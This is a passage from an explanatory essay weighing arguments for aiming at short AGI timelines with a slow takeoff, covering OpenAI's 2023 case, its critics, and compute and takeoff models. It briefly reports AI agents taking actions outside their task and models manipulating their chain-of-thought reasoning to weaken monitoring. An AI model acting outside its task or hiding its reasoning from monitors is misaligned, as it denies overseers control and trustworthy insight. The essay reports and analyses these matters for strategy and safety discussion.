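# How to judge arguments for aiming at a particular AI takeoff scenario

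## What does it mean to aim for a takeoff scenario?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody knows when developers will first build it, or how long AI will then take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a period researchers call the takeoff. A takeoff scenario specifies both, such as AGI in 2029 followed by six years until AI outclasses every human expert. Some AI developers, researchers and campaigners argue that one such scenario is safer than the rest, and that companies or governments should try to bring it about. The best-known example comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a 2023 essay that appears on the forum LessWrong as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI wrote that many of its people thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff.

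### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how capable a system must be to qualify. OpenAI describes AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, instead sets the threshold at doing most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A single system that could stand in for a typical tax accountant, a typical translator and most other desk workers would pass. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a poll of AI specialists and skilled forecasters, uses a much stricter test. A commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five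 times the cost of the human labour.

Timelines are the length of time until someone first builds AGI. A researcher who expects it in 2029 has short timelines, and one who expects it in 2060 has long ones.

A takeoff is slow if it takes years and fast if it takes weeks or months. If a company built AGI in January 2030, AI far beyond any human expert might follow around 2036 in a slow takeoff and by that spring in a fast one. Other writers define these terms differently. Sarma and colleagues report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "slow" for decades to centuries, "fast" for minutes to days, and "moderate" for anything in between, so a two-year takeoff, slow by the first definition, is moderate by his. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, uses economic growth instead and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year.

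A continuous takeoff is one without sudden jumps in capability, whatever its speed. If AI improved by the same modest step every day for three months and ended far beyond human ability, the takeoff would be both fast and continuous. If AI improved gradually over five years except for one overnight leap, the takeoff would be slow but not continuous.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute overhang is available computing power that nobody yet uses for AI, so AI capability could rise quickly once someone starts to. For example, a company with a warehouse of idle chips that it could switch to AI work within a week has a small overhang.

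Where someone sets the bar for AGI also changes how long the takeoff appears to be. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests that people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a milder form of AGI in mind, which lengthens the takeoff they expect. Suppose AI can do most office work in 2027, surpasses the best experts in every field in June 2033 and is far beyond them by December. Someone who counts the 2027 system as AGI will describe a short timeline and a slow takeoff of six years, while someone who waits for the 2033 system will describe a longer timeline and a fast takeoff of six months. Two people can therefore disagree about which scenario to aim for even if they expect the same events.

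### The two-by-two grid

Timelines and takeoff speed together give four cells. The dates below are only examples.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | AGI in 2028, AI far beyond human ability in 2034 | AGI in 2028, AI far beyond human ability a few months later |
| **Long timelines** | AGI in 2055, AI far beyond human ability in 2061 | AGI in 2055, AI far beyond human ability a few months later |

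With short timelines and a slow takeoff, AGI arrives under roughly today's laws and institutions, and the upheaval afterwards is visible to everyone. In the Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra sketches such a takeoff on the assumption that AI can do all the intellectual work of science by mid-2028. AI speeds up the improvement of AI, but this feedback loop gets going only once machines also do the physical work involved, such as making chips. People outside the AI companies would notice changes in the physical world even before AI could do all of science's intellectual work. The world would still become unrecognisable to them within years, but voters and regulators could respond to changes they had seen.

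If timelines are short and takeoff is fast, life outside the laboratories might look almost ordinary until very late. In what Cotra calls the classic view, AI that fully automates AI research makes itself unfathomably superhuman within months, while batteries, materials and spacecraft improve hardly any faster than before. The AI then needs months at most to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Sarma and colleagues point out that when capability grows quickly inside laboratories and spreads slowly outside them, outsiders see little of what is going on until a company decides to deploy its AI.

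Long timelines with a slow takeoff leave the most time. Children grow up with useful but limited AI and become the officials who regulate it, legislatures get several attempts at the rules, and the takeoff itself still lasts years. Sarma and colleagues illustrate the pace with the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. They also warn against relying on the comparison, because software can spread almost immediately.

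Long timelines with a fast takeoff give people the same decades to prepare, but only a few months to use that preparation. By 2055 courts, schools and armies would know the AI of the 2040s well, but it is hard to say how much of that experience would carry over to systems far more capable than their staff.

Some futures fall outside the grid. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff, because automated research may speed up progress only modestly or merely keep it from slowing down. Sarma and colleagues describe a related view that shortages of hardware, data or ideas would put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and AI far beyond human ability.

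### Four premises

To aim for a cell is to choose an action because it makes that cell more likely. Any argument for doing so needs four premises:

1. The chosen cell is safer than the other cells.
2. Some action makes that cell more likely.
3. The actor in question can carry out that action.
4. The action is worth its cost even if the chosen cell does not arrive.

An everyday example shows how they work together. A driver has to cross a mountain pass on a day when snow is expected, and she is deciding whether to leave at 4 a.m. instead of 8 a.m. Crossing is safer when the road is dry, and leaving at 4 makes that more likely. She can leave then only if her car is at home and not at the repair shop. If she leaves at 4 and the snow comes early, she will have to drive through it in the dark.

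An example with invented numbers shows why that last possibility matters. Suppose a dry crossing carries no risk, snow in daylight carries 10 points of risk, and snow in the dark carries 20. If she leaves at eight, the road has a 40% chance of being dry, and her expected risk is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she leaves at four, the chance of a dry road rises to 60%, but her expected risk is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Leaving at four is therefore the worse choice, even though it makes a dry road more likely. It would be better only if it raised the chance of a dry road above 70%, because at 70% her expected risk is 0.3 × 20 = 6, the same as if she leaves at eight.

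The premises fail in similar ways for AI. An argument for aiming at one cell must show more than that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because each speed occurs in two cells. Ordinary forecasts also help little in judging whether an action would make a cell more likely. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help a decision-maker much in judging whether a particular course of action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts instead, such as how timelines would change under a different investment plan. The options also depend on who is acting, since a company can postpone its own next model but not a rival's. If a developer hurries in the hope of a slow takeoff but gets a fast one, the fast takeoff comes sooner than it otherwise would have.

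### Forecasts, preferences and strategies

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, a preference is a claim about what would be best, and a strategy is a plan for what to do. One person can hold all three, and they can conflict. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario with short timelines and a fast takeoff, and stated that they were aiming for predictive accuracy, not recommending anything. In November 2026, several of the same people predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. In the same post, they called for an industry-wide pause to keep it from arriving that soon.

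A forecast can also depend on an assumption about what people will choose. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind both of those works, clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, although the group's published material implied otherwise. Citing such a date to prove that a slowdown is hopeless is circular, because the date assumes that no slowdown takes place.

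The more common mistake is to treat a preference for a scenario as a strategy for bringing it about. OpenAI holds that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one and that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. A reader can accept both preferences without knowing what to do next. One person who wants a slow takeoff may conclude that developers should hurry, believing that an earlier start makes the takeoff more gradual, while another may conclude that they should hold back, believing that restraint makes it slower. They disagree about what their actions would cause. An argument of the form "a slow takeoff is safer, so we should do this" skips that disagreement because it gives no evidence that the action would slow takeoff.

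Treating a goal as a forecast can also distort preparation. A driver makes this mistake if she aims for a dry road and therefore leaves her snow chains at home. An AI company would make the same mistake if it planned its safety research around the years that a slow takeoff would provide and had nothing ready for a fast one.

Even people who agree on a forecast may choose different strategies. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

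### How far forecasts disagree

Forecasts made in 2026 for when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave 2047. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus in February was a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Lifland and colleagues have some of the shortest timelines, giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. Christiano's timelines are nearly as short. Patel (2026), in *Paul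 Christiano*, reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

Definitions explain only part of the spread. Metaculus uses a less demanding definition than the expert panel, but Lifland and colleagues use one at least as demanding as the panel's, AI that beats top experts at virtually every task. People who share a definition also disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at around 20%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed amount of compute.

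Recent progress gives some reason to expect AGI earlier than the expert panel does. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours in early May, before the poll had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks does not settle when AGI will come. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as everyone else. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty"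 for situations like this, in which people cannot agree even on the odds.

### Three strategies

Most proposals for action under that uncertainty take one of three forms. The first is to push on, developing AI quickly now in the hope of a slower takeoff. The second is to slow now, restraining AI development well before AGI exists. The third is to slow later, continuing for now and slowing down near or at AGI if the evidence warrants it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility of slowing down when AI systems come close to improving themselves.

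Which of these a proposal amounts to depends on when the person judging it expects AGI. Christiano wants AI laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A pause in 2026 is an early restraint to someone who expects AGI in 2050, but to someone who expects it in 2027, it comes at about the last moment when slowing later would still be possible.

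## Why might short timelines with a slow takeoff be the safest combination?

In January 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that short timelines with a slow takeoff was the safest world, and also the one he thought was coming (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). On 24 February, in a footnote to *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI gave two reasons for wanting AGI early. Developers would find it easier to coordinate, and takeoff would probably be slower because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would give researchers longer to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and society longer to adapt.

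In October 2025, OpenAI added a notice saying that the essay's account of the company's structure was out of date. The notice, visible in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, does not mention timelines or takeoff.

### The argument in full

A footnote leaves out most of the reasoning. Later in 2023, two researchers outside OpenAI made the strongest case they could in a forum post, though neither fully accepted it. They argued that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps, and that it is more likely if AGI comes soon. They also argued that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, and that humanity can survive a takeoff of this kind.

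A slow takeoff is safer because governments and researchers can respond to each new ability, and can coordinate once the danger is plain. A continuous takeoff, one without large jumps in ability, also helps because many researchers hope to use each generation of AI to help align the next, meaning to get it to act as people intend. If GPT-6 is only a little more capable than GPT-5, then GPT-5 may be able to help check it, but after a large jump it may not. This is also a reason to release AI systems rather than hold them back. If one company withholds a system and a rival releases something similar a year later, the public sees one large jump instead of two small ones.

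A slow takeoff also has a drawback, because it gives more companies and countries time to build powerful AI of their own. The two researchers thought short timelines would partly offset this by leaving the lead with the companies that already had it.

The claim that an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely also depends on those companies. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western, and most accepted that AI could be dangerous. Training took so much compute that outsiders could easily tell who was doing it. The two researchers expected coordination to become harder as more developers entered the field. They also thought the compute overhang was probably smaller than it would be later, though that is a separate and much disputed claim.

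They said survival was the question they understood least. They hoped that leading companies would slow down once a test revealed a dangerous ability, and use the time to solve alignment or agree on a longer slowdown. AI assistants would do much of the research. That plan works only if checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and if an assistant becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

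Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than an earlier model. He also describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task, because they had not learned the principle behind the rule. Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

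### Why long timelines would still be better

The two researchers admitted that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer still. Takeoff would be just as gradual, and people would have more years to prepare for it. They argue for short timelines only because they think short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely.

Some invented numbers show how hurrying could be right even so. Suppose the chance of a good outcome depends on the scenario as follows:

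| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | 80% | 40% |
| **Long timelines** | 90% | 50% |

Long timelines are 10 percentage points safer at either takeoff speed. But suppose takeoff has a 70% chance of being slow if developers hurry and only a 40% chance if they wait. Hurrying then gives a 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68% chance of a good outcome, and waiting gives 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66%. Hurrying would be worse than waiting if it raised the chance of a slow takeoff to less than 65%, and if it had no effect on takeoff speed, it would lower the chance of a good outcome by 10 points.

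### Early criticism

Soon after OpenAI's essay appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) that wanting gradual change is no reason to hurry. A company that wanted society to adjust step by step would wait after each release until people had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from the system. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was expected to announce GPT-4 within months.

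OpenAI's *Ten years* describes releasing early versions of its AI, so that people can get used to them, as one of the company's best decisions. This practice avoids the danger of a company developing powerful AI in secret and releasing it all at once, but it does not determine how long to wait between releases.

Alexander also tried to show what is lost when AI progress speeds up. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected AI far beyond human ability around 2043, but after OpenAI's advances they expected it in 2031. The new forecast left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, although he suspected the forecasters had overreacted. He thought giving up early time makes sense only under three conditions, all of which he doubted: doing so must add time later, a little later time must be as valuable as a lot of early time, and companies and governments must then behave well.

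Another early critic, commenting on *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and Beyond*, accepted that short timelines might help coordination, but only if companies were trying to coordinate. They thought ChatGPT had shortened timelines while making coordination worse, and suspected that Altman was using the argument to rationalise what he already wanted to do. That suspicion may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

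### Is coordination easier now than it will be later?

So far, only a few companies lead the field. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) describes a few organisations that run thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work, and singles out OpenAI and Anthropic. Two or three companies could plausibly agree on a slowdown.

How long such an agreement could last depends on who is close behind the leaders, and leads in AI have tended to be short. Alexander noted that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and that little-known start-ups soon matched its image generator. Some rivals are outside the West. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that came close to o1, which OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier. If rivals are four months behind, leaders who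 stop for six months lose their lead unless the rivals stop too.

The leading AI companies have shown some caution, though most of it is recent. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (ThePrint, 2026), OpenAI spent a year racing to build more powerful AI, then had to slow down to fix the problems this exposed. Altman conceded that the company had made "some missteps".

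The companies probably gave something up by delaying, so these delays are better evidence than promises. But each company chose its own delay, and Anthropic's is only weeks long. Noticeably lengthening a takeoff would take a coordinated slowdown of several months or more.

Coordination may even have become easier since 2023, contrary to what the argument assumes. The two researchers allowed for this, noting that later laboratories might be more cautious if awareness of the danger grew. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on AI development. Hours later, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Neither statement is an agreement, but if such public warnings make one more likely, the case for hurrying in 2023 while coordination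 was still easy was weaker than it looked.

OpenAI's other goals are also in tension with the hope of keeping the number of developers small. In the January 2023 interview, Altman said that several AGIs would be better than one and that competition was good at least until AGI. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from June 2026, describes a future with broadly distributed power as the safer one. Broad distribution could mean many people using AI built by a few companies, but if it means many companies building AI, coordination becomes harder.

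### How much is time during takeoff worth?

Even if hurrying lengthens takeoff, it leaves less time to prepare beforehand. Whether that is a good trade depends on how useful each kind of time is. Let *k* be the number of months before takeoff that do as much good as one month during it.

Suppose hurrying brings AGI forward by 24 months and makes takeoff 6 months longer. The trade pays if 6*k* is greater than 24, so *k* must exceed 4. If the extra 6 months have only a 50% chance of arriving, the expected gain is 3 months, and *k* must exceed 8. In general, giving up *B* months for a probability *p* of gaining *T* months pays only if

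*k* > *B* / (*p* × *T*).

The table gives the value that *k* must exceed when the cost is 24 months.

| Extra months of takeoff | Certain to arrive | 50% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

These figures assume that hurrying never shortens takeoff. If it has a 50% chance of adding six months and a 50% chance of removing three, the expected gain is only 1.5 months and *k* must exceed 16. The required *k* also rises if hurrying brings AGI forward by more. If it did so by 12 years, as the shift in the Metaculus forecast suggests if taken at face value, *k* would have to exceed 6 even if takeoff were certain to last two years longer.

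The only estimates of *k* are guesses. One reader who replied to the two researchers put it at 10 for alignment research, which is high enough to justify a 50% chance of six extra months, but not the gamble that might also shorten takeoff. Another reader guessed that a six-month pause now would mean three fewer months later. That is a trade of two months now for one later, so hurrying is worthwhile whenever *k* is above 2.

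The best evidence for a high *k* is that some safety methods could not exist before the systems they apply to. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Researchers could hardly have tested this properly before models reasoned at length in writing. OpenAI also said in 2023 that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. However, a company that builds such models has an interest in believing this. The examples also don't show whether a month with a better model is worth two earlier months or twenty.

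AI assistants could raise *k* much further. If they did most of the alignment research during takeoff, they might do more in a month than human researchers now do in a year. The assistants could also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, which would increase the work of checking them.

Arguments about regulation give some support to both sides. Lawmakers often act only after an event exposes a problem. Alexander describes a version of the argument in which AI does something frightening, perhaps killing a few people, and governments and researchers finally respond seriously. Five years between that event and far more dangerous AI would be much more useful to them than five months.

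The European Union's AI Act shows how long a response can take. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament added duties for developers of large general-purpose models to its version of the law. The final law's duties for these developers began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after the release. Legislators reacted fairly quickly, but a takeoff lasting two years, or even two and a half, would have ended before their rules took effect. OpenAI acknowledged in its essay that the world's institutions would need more capability and experience to make complex decisions about AGI. Institutions can acquire much of that before takeoff begins.

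There is also evidence against a high *k* for technical work. The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to in 2023 said existing AI already gave them plenty to work on. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Better models can also be harder to study. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because its models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. If that continues, later months of takeoff could be less useful for this work than earlier ones.

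So *k* is probably high for some work and low for other work. Suppose safety research and institution-building matter equally, and *k* is 10 for the research but only 1 for the institutions. The average is 5.5, which is enough if six extra months are certain but not if they are only 50% likely. If a good outcome requires both, even that average is too high, because extra research would not make up for a regulator that doesn't exist yet.

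### Altman's later statements on takeoff speed

Altman's expectations about takeoff have changed since 2023, but even then he did not expect it to be slow throughout. OpenAI predicted in its essay that a transition that started slowly would still happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". If so, some of the extra months might come early in takeoff, when AI is close to human ability and least like the systems researchers most need to study.

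In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was so far much less weird than he would have expected. By February 2026 he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and called this stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He said that OpenAI's internal systems were already speeding up its research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that he and Pachocki also expect AI that does AI research to set the pace of progress.

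In September, Sam Altman told Axios (2026) that much more capable models were coming soon and would be "sobering for everybody". In a podcast released on 6 December, he discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he was not very confident this would go well for people and wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go.

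Altman may be wrong about the speed of takeoff, and a takeoff faster than he expected could still be slower than one that began later. But his revised forecast makes the original trade less attractive to anyone who accepts that forecast. If the chance of gaining six months falls from 50% to 25%, *k* must exceed 16 instead of 8 for the trade to be worthwhile.

A high *k* also becomes a reason to slow down once takeoff is near, because the months gained by slowing down are then the valuable ones. The two researchers cited Christiano's writing on the value of time during takeoff, and he is now among those calling for a pause, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

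## Do short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely?

Hurrying can pay off only if an earlier AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely. OpenAI expected that it would, because coordination would be easier and there would be less of a compute overhang. But the most detailed models of takeoff mostly imply the opposite, that the things that bring AGI sooner also tend to make takeoff faster.

### Scarce chips or room to grow?

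One argument that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely is that an early AGI would arrive while compute is still scarce. Suppose the first AGI needs so many chips that its developer can run only a few copies. Making it much more capable takes more chips, and chip factories take years to build, so its capability grows slowly. If nobody finds the key algorithm until twenty years later, when chips are far cheaper and more plentiful, the first AGI might run on a small cluster, and its developer could have millions of copies working on improving AI within days.

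The reasoning works best if a missing idea delays AGI. If AGI comes late because it needs an enormous amount of compute, developers will probably already be using nearly all the chips they can get when they build it. Whether a deliberate slowdown builds up an overhang is a separate dispute.

The main objection is that the argument is based only on how many chips exist, not on how many more a developer could add. A developer that trains AGI on 1% of the world's AI chips can multiply its compute fifty-fold by raising its share to 50%. If it triples its share every year, that takes about three and a half years and requires no new factories. A developer that already uses 25% can only double its compute this way. So developers have more room to scale up quickly if AGI arrives before spending on compute has peaked.

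In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated that the largest training run could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold just by using a bigger share of the world's chips, but that by 2030 only 10- to 100-fold growth of this kind would remain. Both arguments can therefore be right about compute. There will be more chips in total in 2055 than in 2028, but a larger share of them may still be available to bring in in 2028, and it takes a model to work out which of these differences matters more.

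### Davidson's model

Davidson measures takeoff from the time AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the time it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and would take at most a year of changes to how people work. Most of this period comes before AGI, whereas takeoff in the usual sense starts at AGI. His best guess was that going from AGI to AI far beyond human ability would take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down.

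The model starts with the inputs to AI development, which it combines into a single quantity:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × chip performance per dollar × dollars spent on chips

If all three double, effective compute rises eightfold. Davidson guessed that training AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He estimated that with human investment alone closing that gap, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips. At those rates takeoff would last about eight years, or twelve in a more careful version with extra bottlenecks.

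Automation shortens this. If AI does half of all research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. AI can also do far more work on its half than people did, which might multiply output by up to another factor of four before the remaining human work limits it. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8. In general, automating a fraction *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most the cube of that, so automating 20% multiplies it by 1.25 to 2 and automating 75% by 4 to 64.

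Faster research then produces better algorithms and chips, which raise effective compute. Developers can use that compute to train AI that automates more of the research. AI also makes the economy grow faster, so there is more money for chips. These feedback loops shorten takeoff in Davidson's best-guess scenario from twelve years to about five.

Because most inputs are uncertain, he ran 10,000 simulations with different values, then ran them again assuming that AGI is much easier to build.

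| | Original assumptions | AGI needs about 100,000 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Median year in which AI can automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2034 |
| Median length of takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| One takeoff in ten is shorter than | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| One takeoff in ten is longer than | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

If AGI is easier to build, it will arrive sooner, and takeoff will also be faster for two reasons. First, if AGI needs little more compute than existing models, the gap between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it can't be very large. Second, developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips when they start to cross that gap, so they can cross much of it just by using more chips.

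Davidson's model leaves out training data, delays in putting AI to use, and most kinds of sudden jump. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have also improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures his model predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in these inputs should also shorten takeoff, because developers cross the same gap faster.

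### How a gradual takeoff can bring AGI earlier

In the same model, short timelines and slow takeoff can go together. This happens if weaker AI becomes useful much earlier but AGI is just as hard to build. Customers pay for the weaker AI, investors put more money into chips and research, and researchers use it to work faster. Davidson finds that AGI then arrives sooner, even though takeoff lasts longer.

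A gradual takeoff can cause AGI to arrive early without an early arrival causing the takeoff to be gradual. Consider a toll road that can open in sections. Tolls from the early sections pay for the later ones, so the whole road may be finished sooner than one that has to open all at once. But building a road faster doesn't make it possible to open it in sections.

This matters when people base a strategy on a forecast. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely. Either weaker AI is very useful, AGI arrives in 2030 and takeoff is slow, or weaker AI is of little use, AGI arrives in 2045 and takeoff is fast. A forecaster who doesn't know which is true will find a perfect correlation between early AGI and slow takeoff. Speeding up AI development might move the dates to 2028 and 2040, but it wouldn't make weaker AI more useful, so it wouldn't turn a fast takeoff into a slow one.

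In Davidson's model, hurrying could lengthen takeoff in one way. Developers could take a large share of the world's chips early, so that this source of rapid growth runs out before takeoff starts. By a rough calculation using his growth rates for human investment, if developers increase their share tenfold during takeoff, the remaining 1,000-fold of the 10,000-fold increase takes about 7.5 years at 2.5-fold a year. If they have already increased their share, the full 10,000-fold takes about 10 years at that rate. AGI arrives on the same date either way, and takeoff is longer only because useful AI arrives 2.5 years earlier.

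Automation makes the gain smaller. Davidson found that it shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, which would cut takeoffs of 7.5 and 10 years to 3 and 4 years. AGI would also come somewhat earlier, since AI would have started helping with research sooner.

| What changes | When AGI arrives | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs less compute | Earlier | Faster |
| Weaker AI becomes useful sooner, AGI is as hard as before | Earlier | Slower |
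| Developers take a large share of chips before takeoff starts | Somewhat earlier | Perhaps a year longer |

Developers can choose only the change in the last row. The others are facts about the technology that nobody yet knows.

### Later models and forecasts

The AI Futures Project has modelled takeoff in more detail than Davidson did, focusing on the period after AI takes over research. The model behind *AI 2027* (April 2025) and its successor (December 2025) both cover the progression from full automation of coding to automation of all AI research, and then to AI far beyond human ability. The newer model gives particular weight to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

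Takeoff speed in these models depends mostly on whether each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less time than the one before. In the April model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the last. If one took 10 months, the next would take 7 and the one after that about 5. In the median case of the December model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. If one took 10 months, the next would take 12 and the one after that more than 14. Growth in compute makes takeoff faster than those figures alone suggest, but the median takeoff is still slower than in the April model. The AI Futures Project also moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later.

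The December model links short timelines with fast takeoffs. Doublings speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all its simulations. That share rises to 35% among simulations in which AI outperforms human coders by 2027. Some assumptions raise the effect of automation both before and after AI passes human coders. The forecasters also assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding tends to do so at research taste, so they built part of the correlation into the model.

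Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, doubts that the link is real. He suspects that takeoff after long timelines would be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute will have built up and the first methods to reach AGI will probably use it inefficiently. Improving those methods would bring large gains at once. His reasoning is close to OpenAI's argument, though the results of his own model suggest otherwise.

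Revisions to forecasts do little to settle whether short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved to later timelines and slower takeoffs. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire software staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later that year, the group began to account for the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from better algorithms, which made its modelled takeoffs somewhat slower. The forecasters changed their assumptions for separate reasons, so neither year's revisions show how fast takeoff would be if AGI came earlier.

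A later AGI would not guarantee a slow takeoff either. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The simpler model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It argues that takeoff will probably be slower the later this happens, for two reasons. First, AI can improve AI through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software improves fastest, and AI will probably automate work on it first, so an early takeoff would be driven largely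 by better software, while a late one would be more likely to depend on building chips. Second, if each improvement in AI is harder to make, progress is slower both before and after AGI.

Both are reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AGI turns out to come late, but they don't show that postponing AGI would slow takeoff. If improvements are easy to make, they would be just as easy after a law delayed AGI by ten years. Similarly, Davidson's point about useful weaker AI doesn't show that hurrying AGI would slow takeoff.

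### How far AI already speeds up AI research

All these forecasts depend on how much AI helps with AI research before AGI exists. In 2023 this was mostly guesswork, but there is now direct evidence from inside a leading company. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on its models, compute and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

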